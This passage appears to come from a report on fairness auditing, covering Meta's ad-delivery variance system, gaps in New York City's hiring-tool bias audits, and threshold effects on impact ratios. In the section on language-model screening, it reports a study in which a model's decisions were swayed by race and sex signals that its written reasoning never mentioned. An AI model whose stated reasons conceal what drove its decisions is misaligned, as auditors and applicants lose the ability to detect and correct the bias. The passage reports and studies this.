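Imana and colleagues tested the system using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the declaration, so the researchers used six others, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each on three audiences for race and three for gender, which made 36 pairs.

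For each audience, the researchers took 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so they chose black and white voters from different parts of the state and inferred viewers' race from their location. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

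The system did what the settlement required. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, and fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

These figures rely on an estimate of Meta's baseline, which the researchers could not see. They averaged the results of the advertisements that ran with the system on, which tends to make those advertisements look close to the baseline. But calculating the baseline from the number of people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts gave almost the same shares, 43% black and 45% male, compared with 42% and 45% from averaging, so the improvement by race is probably real.

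The system also reduced the number of people who saw the advertisements by an average of 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person. Each pair used two separate audiences to keep the advertisements from competing with each other, so rival advertisers may account for some of the difference in any one pair.

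Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, both groups lost access. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain for the other. The result shows that levelling down can happen on the live system, but not that black people looking for homes lost out, because there were only six pairs and this advertisement had originally favoured black users and women.

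The loss of reach was also avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for black men, black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of these, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes.

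Another test suggests that the settlement's binding targets made a difference. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, where the targets did not apply. When the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as housing, black users received 43% to 44% of the impressions. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, much closer to the 60% to 65% without the system. The test used only one advertisement, shown to three audiences.

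### Which advertisers the targets cover

Coverage counts every advertisement equally, whether it has 2,000 impressions or 2 million. The final target for race lets 19% of the larger advertisements exceed the 10% limit by any amount, and these could be the ones with the most impressions.

Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using public data on about 33,000 political advertisements with a total of 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that housing advertisements vary in size in a similar way. The exempt 19% of advertisements would account for about 19% of impressions if they were chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the largest. In the second case, Meta could meet its target while most impressions came from advertisements that had missed the limit.

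Imana and colleagues describe this scenario as hypothetical and offer no evidence that Meta exempted large advertisers. According to the Justice Department, the system was to operate on all housing advertisements. But the coverage figure alone would not reveal an exemption. Guidehouse had impression counts for each advertisement, so it could have checked whether the failures were concentrated among the advertisements with the most impressions, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

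### A test for any target

The Department negotiated this metric with Meta, and the settlement states openly that it counts impressions, so the metric's weakness is not evidence of deceit. Both sides may have chosen it because it matched the complaint and Meta could measure it. Evidence of deceit would be something like internal records showing that Meta knew fewer people were seeing the advertisements and told the Department otherwise.

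Before accepting a target, an auditor can ask whether the operator could meet it while leaving the people harmed no better off. To answer, the auditor has to identify those people and what they lack, then look for the easiest way to pass without giving it to them. For Meta's housing advertisements, the people harmed are those who never see an opportunity, and the last three rows of the table all describe ways to pass without reaching any more of them.

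Each way of passing was possible because a requirement was missing. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring the number of people reached in each group, which would reveal repeat viewings. They also suggest barring the system from reducing an advertisement's total impressions and applying coverage targets separately to small and large campaigns. Maintaining total impressions would not be enough by itself, because repeat viewings could offset a fall in the number of people reached. The auditor therefore needs to compare each group's reach with and without the system.

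The same question applies to unfavourable decisions. In the welfare fraud example, innocent people in group B were flagged more often than those in group A. The city could make the false positive rates equal by flagging 27 more innocent people in A, but the same 60 innocent people in B would still be under investigation.

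## Checking whose data were counted: New York City's hiring audits

Meta's targets counted impressions, although the harm fell on people. New York City's hiring audits use selection rates, which are closer to the harm because an applicant whom the software rejects usually loses the chance of an interview. But a selection rate describes only the applicants in the calculation, and the city's rules let an auditor leave out many of an employer's applicants and include applicants to other employers.

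### What an audit must report

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that tests a hiring or promotion tool for disparate impact. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) require the auditor to calculate at least a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group, which makes 23 ratios. For tools that only produce scores, the auditor uses a median-based rate instead of a selection rate.

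The employer then posts a summary on its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also include the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool.

The law has no pass mark, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that employers don't have to act on the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and a bad ratio on a public website could prompt a lawsuit, so employers still have a reason to want good figures.

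### Finding the audits

Nobody keeps a public register of these reports, so researchers have had to search for them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job seekers.

That is a compliance rate of about 5% for the reports, but the rate of non-compliance can't be worked out because of null compliance, meaning that a missing report doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, for instance because its score outweighs every other criterion, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. An employer without a report may also be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that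 it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion could explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, since employers with worse results had reason not to publish them, but their data can't test this explanation.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending 18 months going through careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. One report on an auditor's site sometimes led them to several more. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The researchers expect that they missed some reports. The percentages below describe audits that someone chose to publish, not hiring in New York as a whole.

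In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest followed no clear pattern.

An audit with 23 ratios has 23 chances to produce a low one, even if the tool is unbiased, so the 53% doesn't measure the share of biased tools. In the city's résumé example, the 14 combinations of race and sex range from 17 to 412 people. If a tool gave everyone in groups of those sizes a 47% chance of selection, I calculate that at least one of the 14 ratios would fall below 0.8 by luck more than nine times in ten. Without the three smallest groups, it would still happen more than half the time.

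The other 47% are no more reliable as a sign of fairness. Data on race or sex were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for well over half of applicants in several. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even though it lacked these data for the vast majority of people the tools had assessed.

### Small groups

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women, who are 17 of 2,571 applicants. The auditor could lawfully omit it, leaving no ratio below 0.8 in the report.

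Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often omitted the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for Native American or Alaska Native applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that these groups would nearly always fall under the limit in an applicant pool resembling New York's population. Men and women of two or more races, who make up 1.57% and 1.83% of the population, would also fall under it when counted separately. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells audits, want the city to abolish the exclusion.

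Ratios for tiny groups are noisy, but a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. In the city's other worked example, a group of 4 among 168 applicants is 2.4% of the total, so the auditor must report its ratio. In a dataset of 4 million applications, an auditor could leave out a group of 80,000. A minimum number of people, or an interval around each ratio, would deal with the noise better.

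If the employer follows the rule, the exclusion hides less than it seems to, because the summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. A reader can then calculate the missing ratio with one division.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The calculation leaves out applicants who don't state their race or sex. The employer has to publish the number of these applicants, but it has no upper limit. DCWP also forbids auditors to use inferred data in place of the missing information, although Meta does this for race.

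The published figures still allow a reader to work out how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected a, and the audit has x applicants of unknown race. The group's rate would be lowest if all x belonged to it and the tool had rejected every one of them, and highest if all x belonged to it and the tool had selected every one. So

a/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x)

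In the résumé example, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. White applicants had the highest selection rate, 51.7%. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. The table counts all 250 as of unknown race and leaves the white rate unchanged, as Gerchick and colleagues do in their calculation.

| Assumption about the 250 | Black applicants' selection rate | Impact ratio |
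| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out, as in the report | 170/390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All 250 are black | 170/640 to 420/640, or 26.6% to 65.6% | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| 38 are black, the same share as among known applicants | 170/428 to 208/428, or 39.7% to 48.6% | 0.77 to 0.94 |

At the top of the widest range, black applicants would have the highest rate, and the ratio for white applicants would fall to 0.79. The number of people needed to change the result may be a more useful figure. If 22 of the 250 were black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the reported ratio of 0.84 would fall below 0.8.

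When Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, including those that were already low. This is an upper bound because the calculation assigns all the missing applicants to one group, then assigns the same people to the next group, and so on, even though they can't all belong to every group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group.

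Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. The share of ratios that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28%. This isn't an estimate either, because the lower bound still treats every missing applicant as rejected. Earlier research on how employers collect such data also led them to doubt that missing applicants resemble the rest. For example, people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race. I take the two figures as evidence that enough data are often missing to change an audit's result, but not of how often the result does change.

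The 0.51 in the table isn't the lowest possible ratio, because the calculation holds the other groups' rates fixed. If 100 of the unknown applicants were Native Americans whom the tool selected, and the other 150 were black applicants whom it rejected, the selection rate for Native Americans would be 84%. That group, which has only 41 known members, would become the comparison group, and the ratio for black applicants would be 0.38. This scenario is far-fetched, but it shows how easily a small group can change the ratios when many applicants' groups are unknown.

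### Other employers' applicants

Under New York City's rules, an audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the result if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the pooled data.

Pooling is a problem because employers set different thresholds. For example, a warehouse firm might set a threshold of 40, while a bank using the same software sets it at 70.

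| Employer | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse firm | 400/500 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | 1.00 |
| Bank | 100/500 = 20% | 50/500 = 10% | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 500/1,000 = 50% | 450/1,000 = 45% | 0.90 |

The bank could post the pooled ratio of 0.90 on its website while selecting black applicants at half the rate of white ones. Pooling can also create a disparity that neither employer has. If the warehouse selected 80% of each group and the bank selected 20% of each, neither would show a disparity. But the pooled ratio could be far below 0.8 if most black applicants had applied to the bank and most white applicants to the warehouse.

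In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this kind of averaging in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. Across all the applications, the software recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group's ratio was also above 0.8, as pymetrics researchers had reported earlier.

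The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, which is how adverse impact is judged under the federal guidelines. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 10.6% still showed adverse impact against black applicants. About 26% of the applications from black applicants went to positions with adverse impact. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, of a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced.

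Race was missing for about 60% of applicants in these data. The researchers also applied one cut-off to every position, although some clients used the scores differently. The pooled ratio therefore concealed disparities between positions even with the same threshold for all of them, and employers' own thresholds could have made those disparities larger or smaller.

In the New York reports, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying results. Pooling data from several employers could innocently explain the overlap, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from its report whether the results reflect JetBlue's own applicants.

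The rules don't restrict where or when the data come from, either, although DCWP says an audit should explain any limits on the data it uses. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the population breakdowns in some published audits that the data weren't from New York. They recommend using only local hiring data from the past 12 months.

### Invented applicants

An auditor who has too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data, which DCWP defines as any data that didn't come from using the tool on real candidates. DCWP has not said what counts as statistically significant, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from and why the auditor needed them.

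Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the 44 reports and could not identify the type of data in another 9%. One audit generated the applicants' scores with a standard Python random-number function. With random scores, about half of every group will score above the median, so with enough invented applicants the impact ratios will all be close to 1, regardless of how the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

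Test data can be valuable because an auditor could run realistic résumés through the actual software and learn about it before any real applicant is at risk. But the law defines a bias audit as including a test of the tool, and scores from a random number generator don't seem to test it. I doubt that an audit based on such scores complies, even with a full explanation attached.

### A different comparison group

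The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which means the auditor had compared against a different group.

The choice of comparison group can decide whether a ratio falls below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants. The definition requires comparison with the small group, which gives black applicants a ratio of 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. Using white applicants as the comparison group instead gives black applicants a ratio of 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 and the small group a ratio of 1.20.

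Most of the audits with ratios above 1 came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which described the aggregation method that produced them. Another audit seems to have chosen its comparison group only from groups above 2% of the data. That is a sensible way to avoid basing every ratio on a handful of people, and the 2% exclusion arguably permits it. Gerchick and colleagues attribute the problem to differing interpretations. Whatever the motive, a ratio above 1 is easy to spot, and anyone with the selection rates can recalculate it.

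### Reports that replace earlier ones

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors were replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. They began saving permanent copies, but the owner of one report took it down before they had saved it, so they had to drop it from the study.

The rules require employers to post only the most recent audit, so replacing an old report appears to be lawful, but it makes changes over time hard to see. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports, and without a version number, outsiders could not tell whether a different ratio reflected a change to the tool.

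### What the rules allow

Most of these practices are legal, which matters to anyone who wants to accuse an employer of something.

| Practice | What the rules allow | What breaks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small groups | Omitting the impact ratio of a group under 2% | Omitting its size, its selection rate or the reason |
| Unknown race or sex | Any number of unknown applicants | Not publishing the number, or inferring race or sex |
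| Pooled data | Data from other employers and other kinds of job | Relying on them after using the tool without contributing data |
| Test data | Invented data when real data are too few | Invented data when real data suffice, or no explanation of their source |
| Comparison group | Arguably, ignoring groups under 2% | Otherwise comparing with any group but the most selected |
| Old reports | Replacing last year's report | Removing the current summary within six months of the tool's last use |

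Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches of the rules. The most common apparent breach was omitting the date the employer began using the tool, which the summary must include. They couldn't find this date in 86% of the audits. They knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, though WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that now takes a closer interest in algorithmic decisions.

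### Accounting for every applicant

An auditor should start with the number of people the tool assessed and check that the report includes all of them, either in a group or as unknown. The tables should also agree with one another, but those in the city's résumé example don't. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, while the table by race and sex lists 395, with 172 selected. Leaving out 13 people of unknown sex could explain the difference in applicants, but not the difference of 32 selections. The second table's figures give Hispanic applicants an impact ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.97. The figures are invented and the discrepancy is probably a mistake, but it has been in the official model for these audits since 2023, and a reader can find it by adding a few numbers.

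The audit report should also include the operator's own data for each job, with the threshold that applied. If the operator has too few applicants for a firm conclusion, the report can show the operator's figures beside the pooled ones, along with the number of pooled applicants who were the operator's own. An operator that has never used the tool has no such data, so its first audit should be treated as provisional until the data exist.

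The report should give bounds next to every ratio to account for applicants of unknown race or sex. The operator can usually calculate much tighter bounds than an outsider, because it knows what the tool decided about these applicants even if it doesn't know their race or sex. Suppose the tool selected 118 of the 250 unknown applicants in the résumé example and rejected 132. At worst, all of the rejected applicants and none of the selected ones were black, and the selection rate for black applicants was 170/522, or 32.6%. At best, all of the selected applicants and none of the rejected ones were black, and the rate was 288/508, or 56.7%. With the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio is between 0.63 and 1.10, whereas an outsider could only place it between 0.51 and 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues recommend for this reason that audits publish the selection rate of unknown applicants, which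 the law doesn't require.

All of this depends on data that the audited company supplies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them together with the developers and auditors, to check whether the data match the system in use. Operators should also keep every old report online at its own address, with the tool's version number and the period the data cover, and file a copy with the regulator. Until operators are required to do this, anyone who may need a report later should save a dated copy on the day they find it.

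## Measuring disparity at the threshold in use

Even an audit that accounts for every applicant usually measures disparity at only one threshold. With the same software and applicants, the impact ratio can be 0.85 for an employer that interviews the top half and 0.62 for one that interviews the top 2%.

### One set of scores, several ratios

Suppose a tool scores 10,000 applicants from group A and 10,000 from group B. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B. This difference is small, since a random applicant from A would outscore one from B only about 56% of the time.

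The share of a group that passes a threshold t is

selection rate = 1 − Φ((t − mean)/standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The impact ratio for B is its selection rate divided by A's. At a threshold of 1.29, it is (1 − Φ(1.39))/(1 − Φ(1.19)) = 0.0823/0.1170 = 0.70.

| Threshold | Share passing overall | A selected | B selected | Gap in points | Impact ratio for B | B's rejection rate ÷ A's |
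| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.29 | 90% | 9,177 | 8,830 | 3.5 | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| 0 (the median) | 50% | 5,398 | 4,602 | 8.0 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 1.29 | 10% | 1,170 | 823 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 2.06 | 2% | 250 | 154 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.01 |

The impact ratio falls with each row of the table and drops below 0.8 once the employer selects fewer than about 32% of applicants. The gap between the selection rates, in percentage points, is largest at the median and almost disappears at the top 2%. An operator with a strict threshold could therefore make the disparity look small by reporting the gap instead of the ratio.

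With a lenient threshold, the impact ratio makes a tool look fairer than the ratio of rejection rates does. In the first row, nearly everyone passes, so both selection rates are close to 1, and so is their ratio. But the tool rejects 1,170 people in B and only 823 in A. In a check that most people pass, such as a background check, the harm comes from being rejected, and an impact ratio of 0.96 does not show that B's rejection rate is 42% higher. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so the auditor should also report the ratio of rejection rates.

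### When a higher threshold widens a gap

If the employer raises the threshold from 0 to 0.1, A loses 398 of its selected applicants and B loses 395, so the gap in percentage points hardly changes. But those losses are 7.4% of A's 5,398 selected applicants and 8.6% of B's 4,602, so the impact ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

Let f be the density of a group's scores at the threshold and S the group's selection rate. As the threshold rises, the gap S_A − S_B changes at the rate f_B − f_A, so it widens if B's scores are denser there than A's and narrows if they are less dense. The impact ratio S_B/S_A falls if f_B/S_B is greater than f_A/S_A, which means that B is losing a larger fraction of its selected members than A. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the group with the lower mean always loses the larger fraction, so every increase in the threshold lowers its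 selection rate relative to the other group's.

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) proved in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that the gap in points behaves similarly for many other distributions. This holds when one group's share of the people at each score starts below its share of the whole population and crosses it only once as scores rise. That group is then ahead at every threshold, and the gap grows up to the crossing point and shrinks after it. The gaps in true and false positive rates also have single peaks under a similar condition, if group membership adds no information about who is qualified once the score is known. These peaks can lie at different scores, so the threshold with the largest gap in interviews may not have the largest gap in error rates.

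Estornell and colleagues mainly studied people who adjust their applications to get past a threshold, which has the same effect as lowering it. In the example above, the gap is 7.6 points at a threshold of 0.3 and 4.8 points at 1.0, so the stricter threshold looks fairer by this measure. But if rejected applicants can inflate their scores by up to 1 point, the effective thresholds drop to −0.7 and 0. The gaps become 6.2 and 8.0 points, and the stricter threshold is now less fair. They found that such reversals were common in experiments on several datasets.

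Two groups can also have the same average score and fare very differently. Suppose both averages are 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in A and 0.8 in B. This could happen if the tool has less information about people in B and so scores them closer to the average.

| Threshold | A selected | B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.2 | 8,849 | 9,332 | 0.95 (A is behind) |
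| 0 (the median) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2,743 | 2,266 | 0.83 (B is behind) |
| 1.2 | 1,151 | 668 | 0.58 (B is behind) |
| 2.0 | 228 | 62 | 0.27 (B is behind) |

Here group A has more people at both extremes, so the single-crossing condition fails. Raising the threshold from −1.2 to 0 removes a disparity against group A, and raising it further creates one against group B. The gap in percentage points peaks at a threshold of about 0.89 and then narrows, while the ratio keeps falling.

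### Fair scores and unfair decisions

An auditor therefore can't clear a system by examining its scores alone. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Mind the Gap*, give an extreme example. In a past hiring round, a company hired 49% of women and 51% of men. It trains a model whose only input is each applicant's sex, so every woman gets a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100, although the scores match the past hiring rates exactly.

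Thresholding can also hide a difference. If the scores were 0.51 and 0.99, the company would hire everyone.

No real employer would use a model like this, and real scores vary within each group, so the jump would be smaller. The example is more useful for showing how Plecko and Bareinboim divide the final gap, attributing 2 points to the past outcomes and 98 to the threshold. US law lets an employer defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to specify whether that defence covers only the part of a gap inherited from past outcomes or also the part that the threshold adds.

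### New York's median measure

New York City's rules have a problem with thresholds as well as with whose data an audit counts. For tools that only produce scores, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, so the calculation doesn't use the employer's own threshold.

In the first example, the reported ratio would be 0.85 whether the employer interviewed half the applicants or the top 2%. In the second, it would be a perfect 1.00, even if the employer's threshold were 1.2 and its actual ratio were 0.58.

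The city's worked example of a scoring tool gives women a ratio of 0.82. If the scores of men and women in that example followed bell curves of equal spread, an employer that interviewed the top 10% would have a ratio of about 0.65. With unequal spreads, the ratio could be higher or lower, and the published figures don't include the spreads.

The median has some advantages. A vendor often doesn't know what thresholds its customers will use, and a fixed reference point lets readers compare tools. It also prevents an employer from choosing a lenient threshold just for the audit. Half the sample lies above the median, so the ratio there is less noisy than one based on a handful of top scorers. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add the ratio at the employer's real threshold.

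The city's first draft used an even weaker measure, the ratio of the groups' mean scores. The city replaced it with the median version, but in January 2023 the auditing company Holistic AI warned that scores with two peaks could make the new measure misleading too. The city adopted the rule with the median measure that April. Holistic AI's comment is listed on DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

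### Alternatives to the median

Four of the company's researchers detailed the objection in *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), using pairs of groups for which the median measure showed no disparity. In one pair, the first group scores around 50 out of 100, while half of the second scores around 20 and the other half around 80. The ratio at the median is 1, even though a low threshold rejects only members of the second group and a high one selects only members of that group.

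In another pair of groups, the lower halves are identical, with scores around 30. One group's upper half scores around 70 and the other's around 80. The median again shows almost no disparity. But if the scores in each upper half have a standard deviation of 5, a threshold of 75 selects about 8% of the first group and 42% of the second.

Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible threshold. Let p be the share of applicants the employer rejects and R(p) a group's impact ratio at that point. They combine the results into a single number in two ways:

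AucDI = the average of R(p) over all values of p

PfDI = the share of values of p for which R(p) is at least 0.8

Both measures can give more weight to the thresholds an employer is likely to use. In their tests, Filippi and colleagues weighted all values of p equally. They treated a result below 0.8 on either measure as a warning, but noted that other limits are possible.

With equal weights, the first example in this section triggers a warning under PfDI but not under AucDI. PfDI is about 0.68, because the ratio is at least 0.8 only when the employer selects 32% or more. AucDI is about 0.84, because the average includes many lenient thresholds with ratios close to 1. An employer that interviews the top 10% would have a ratio of 0.70 despite an acceptable AucDI. Averaging over thresholds that nobody uses can therefore hide a disparity at the one in use, much as pooling employers can.

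Filippi and colleagues also tested the measures on real data from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, and turned the scores into decisions with a threshold of 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates whose gender and ethnicity were known. For each model, the researchers compared the impact ratios at the median with those at 50, once by gender and once by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons.

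In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the same groups fell below 0.8 at both thresholds. The other four were all comparisons by ethnicity, and the table shows the group in each that fell below 0.8 at only one threshold.

| Model | Group | Ratio of mean scores | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the threshold of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
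| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The disagreement over predictor 1 is trivial, because the two ratios differ by little more than 0.01 and fall on opposite sides of the limit. The other three differences are about 0.1 each. For predictor 2, the median made the disparity look larger than it was at the threshold in use, so the median can overstate or understate disparity. For predictors 1, 3 and 5, the ratio of mean scores was well above 0.8 but the ratio at 50 was below 0.8, which supports the city's decision to drop the comparison of means.

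This is modest evidence against the median, since it comes from one company and the paper gives no confidence intervals or group sizes. Part of the difference could be noise, because people of two or more ethnicities may have been a small group. But the threshold was in the middle of the scale, which made this a fairly easy test for the median. An employer that interviews one applicant in twenty would usually have a threshold much further from the median.

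Filippi and colleagues say an auditor should measure the actual decisions when the threshold is known, and they recommend their own measures for cases with no fixed threshold. For recruiters who read down a ranked list until they have enough candidates, Filippi and colleagues suggest measures designed for rankings. They also mention the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions. Its statistic is the largest percentage-point gap at any threshold, which is 8.0 points in the first example. A small value doesn't rule out a low impact ratio, because the ratio was low at the top 2% even though the gap there was only 1 point.

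### When an instruction takes the place of a threshold

Some employers now ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, whether to interview each applicant. If the model answers yes or no without a score, how strict it is depends on the wording of its instructions, known as the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how the prompt affects bias. They used 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only details that signalled race or sex, such as the name and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, and the main results are averages over the four. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same résumés.

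In simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the warnings kept bias close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding Meta's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now favoured black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, a smaller model that anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

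When the researchers asked the three commercial models to give brief reasons before answering, the same context produced no measurable bias. The bias returned when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. For Claude, they also switched from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at this step, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the strict instruction. Across the experiments, the bias consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

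The acceptance rates partly explain this. Mistral accepted 86.9% of candidates in the simple setting and 39.7% in the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, there is little room for a gap, as in the first row of the first table. But if the model's underlying scores followed a bell curve and a fixed preference caused a 2-point gap at 86.9% acceptance, the gap at 39.7% would be about 4 points, not 11. The context seems to have increased the preference as well. The impact ratio for white candidates fell from roughly 0.98 to 0.76.

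Telling a model to be selective also doesn't reliably set its threshold. Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet that the company had more than 200 applications and could interview 20 people. It accepted 39% of candidates and favoured black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the race or sex signal for 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who relied on its explanations would have missed the bias.

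The researchers greatly reduced the bias in the downloadable models by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex. But in one, Gemma-3 12B, the correction also raised the acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to make the corrected model stricter, then measure the disparity again.

The tests covered only black and white candidates and two sexes, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the size and direction of the bias may be different now. The study still gives auditors a reason to use the employer's full prompt, including any instruction about how many people to accept.

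### The threshold sweep

In a threshold sweep, the auditor reports the fairness measures at every plausible threshold instead of one. This takes little work when a tool produces scores, because the auditor can calculate them all from a single file of scores and groups. A file of yes-or-no decisions isn't enough, so the auditor needs to ask for the scores. If the tool is a language model that gives no scores, the auditor has to run the résumés again under each instruction the employer might use.

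The range of thresholds tested should come from the operator's past settings and its workload. A company with 100 interview places and between 500 and 2,000 applicants for each job will select between 5% and 20% of them. The test should cover that range with a margin on both sides, along with the vendor's default setting. Including the median score allows comparison with New York's published figures. Each row of results should give the threshold score and the share of applicants selected, because the same score may select a different share next year.

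The auditor should set a tolerance for both selection and rejection rates before seeing the results. One reasonable choice is an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a rejection rate no more than 1.25 times the other group's. The three verdicts that Huang and Hooker use for insurance prices also work here. A threshold passes if the confidence intervals for both ratios lie within the tolerance, and fails if either interval lies wholly outside it. Otherwise, the data are insufficient.

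The next table applies this to the first example, converted to a scale with an overall mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. In this version, the audit covered 10,000 applicants from each group and found exactly the expected rates.

| Threshold | Share selected | Impact ratio for B (95% interval) | B's rejection rate ÷ A's (95% interval) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
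| 41 | 81% | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.95) | 1.34 (1.26 to 1.42) | Fail |
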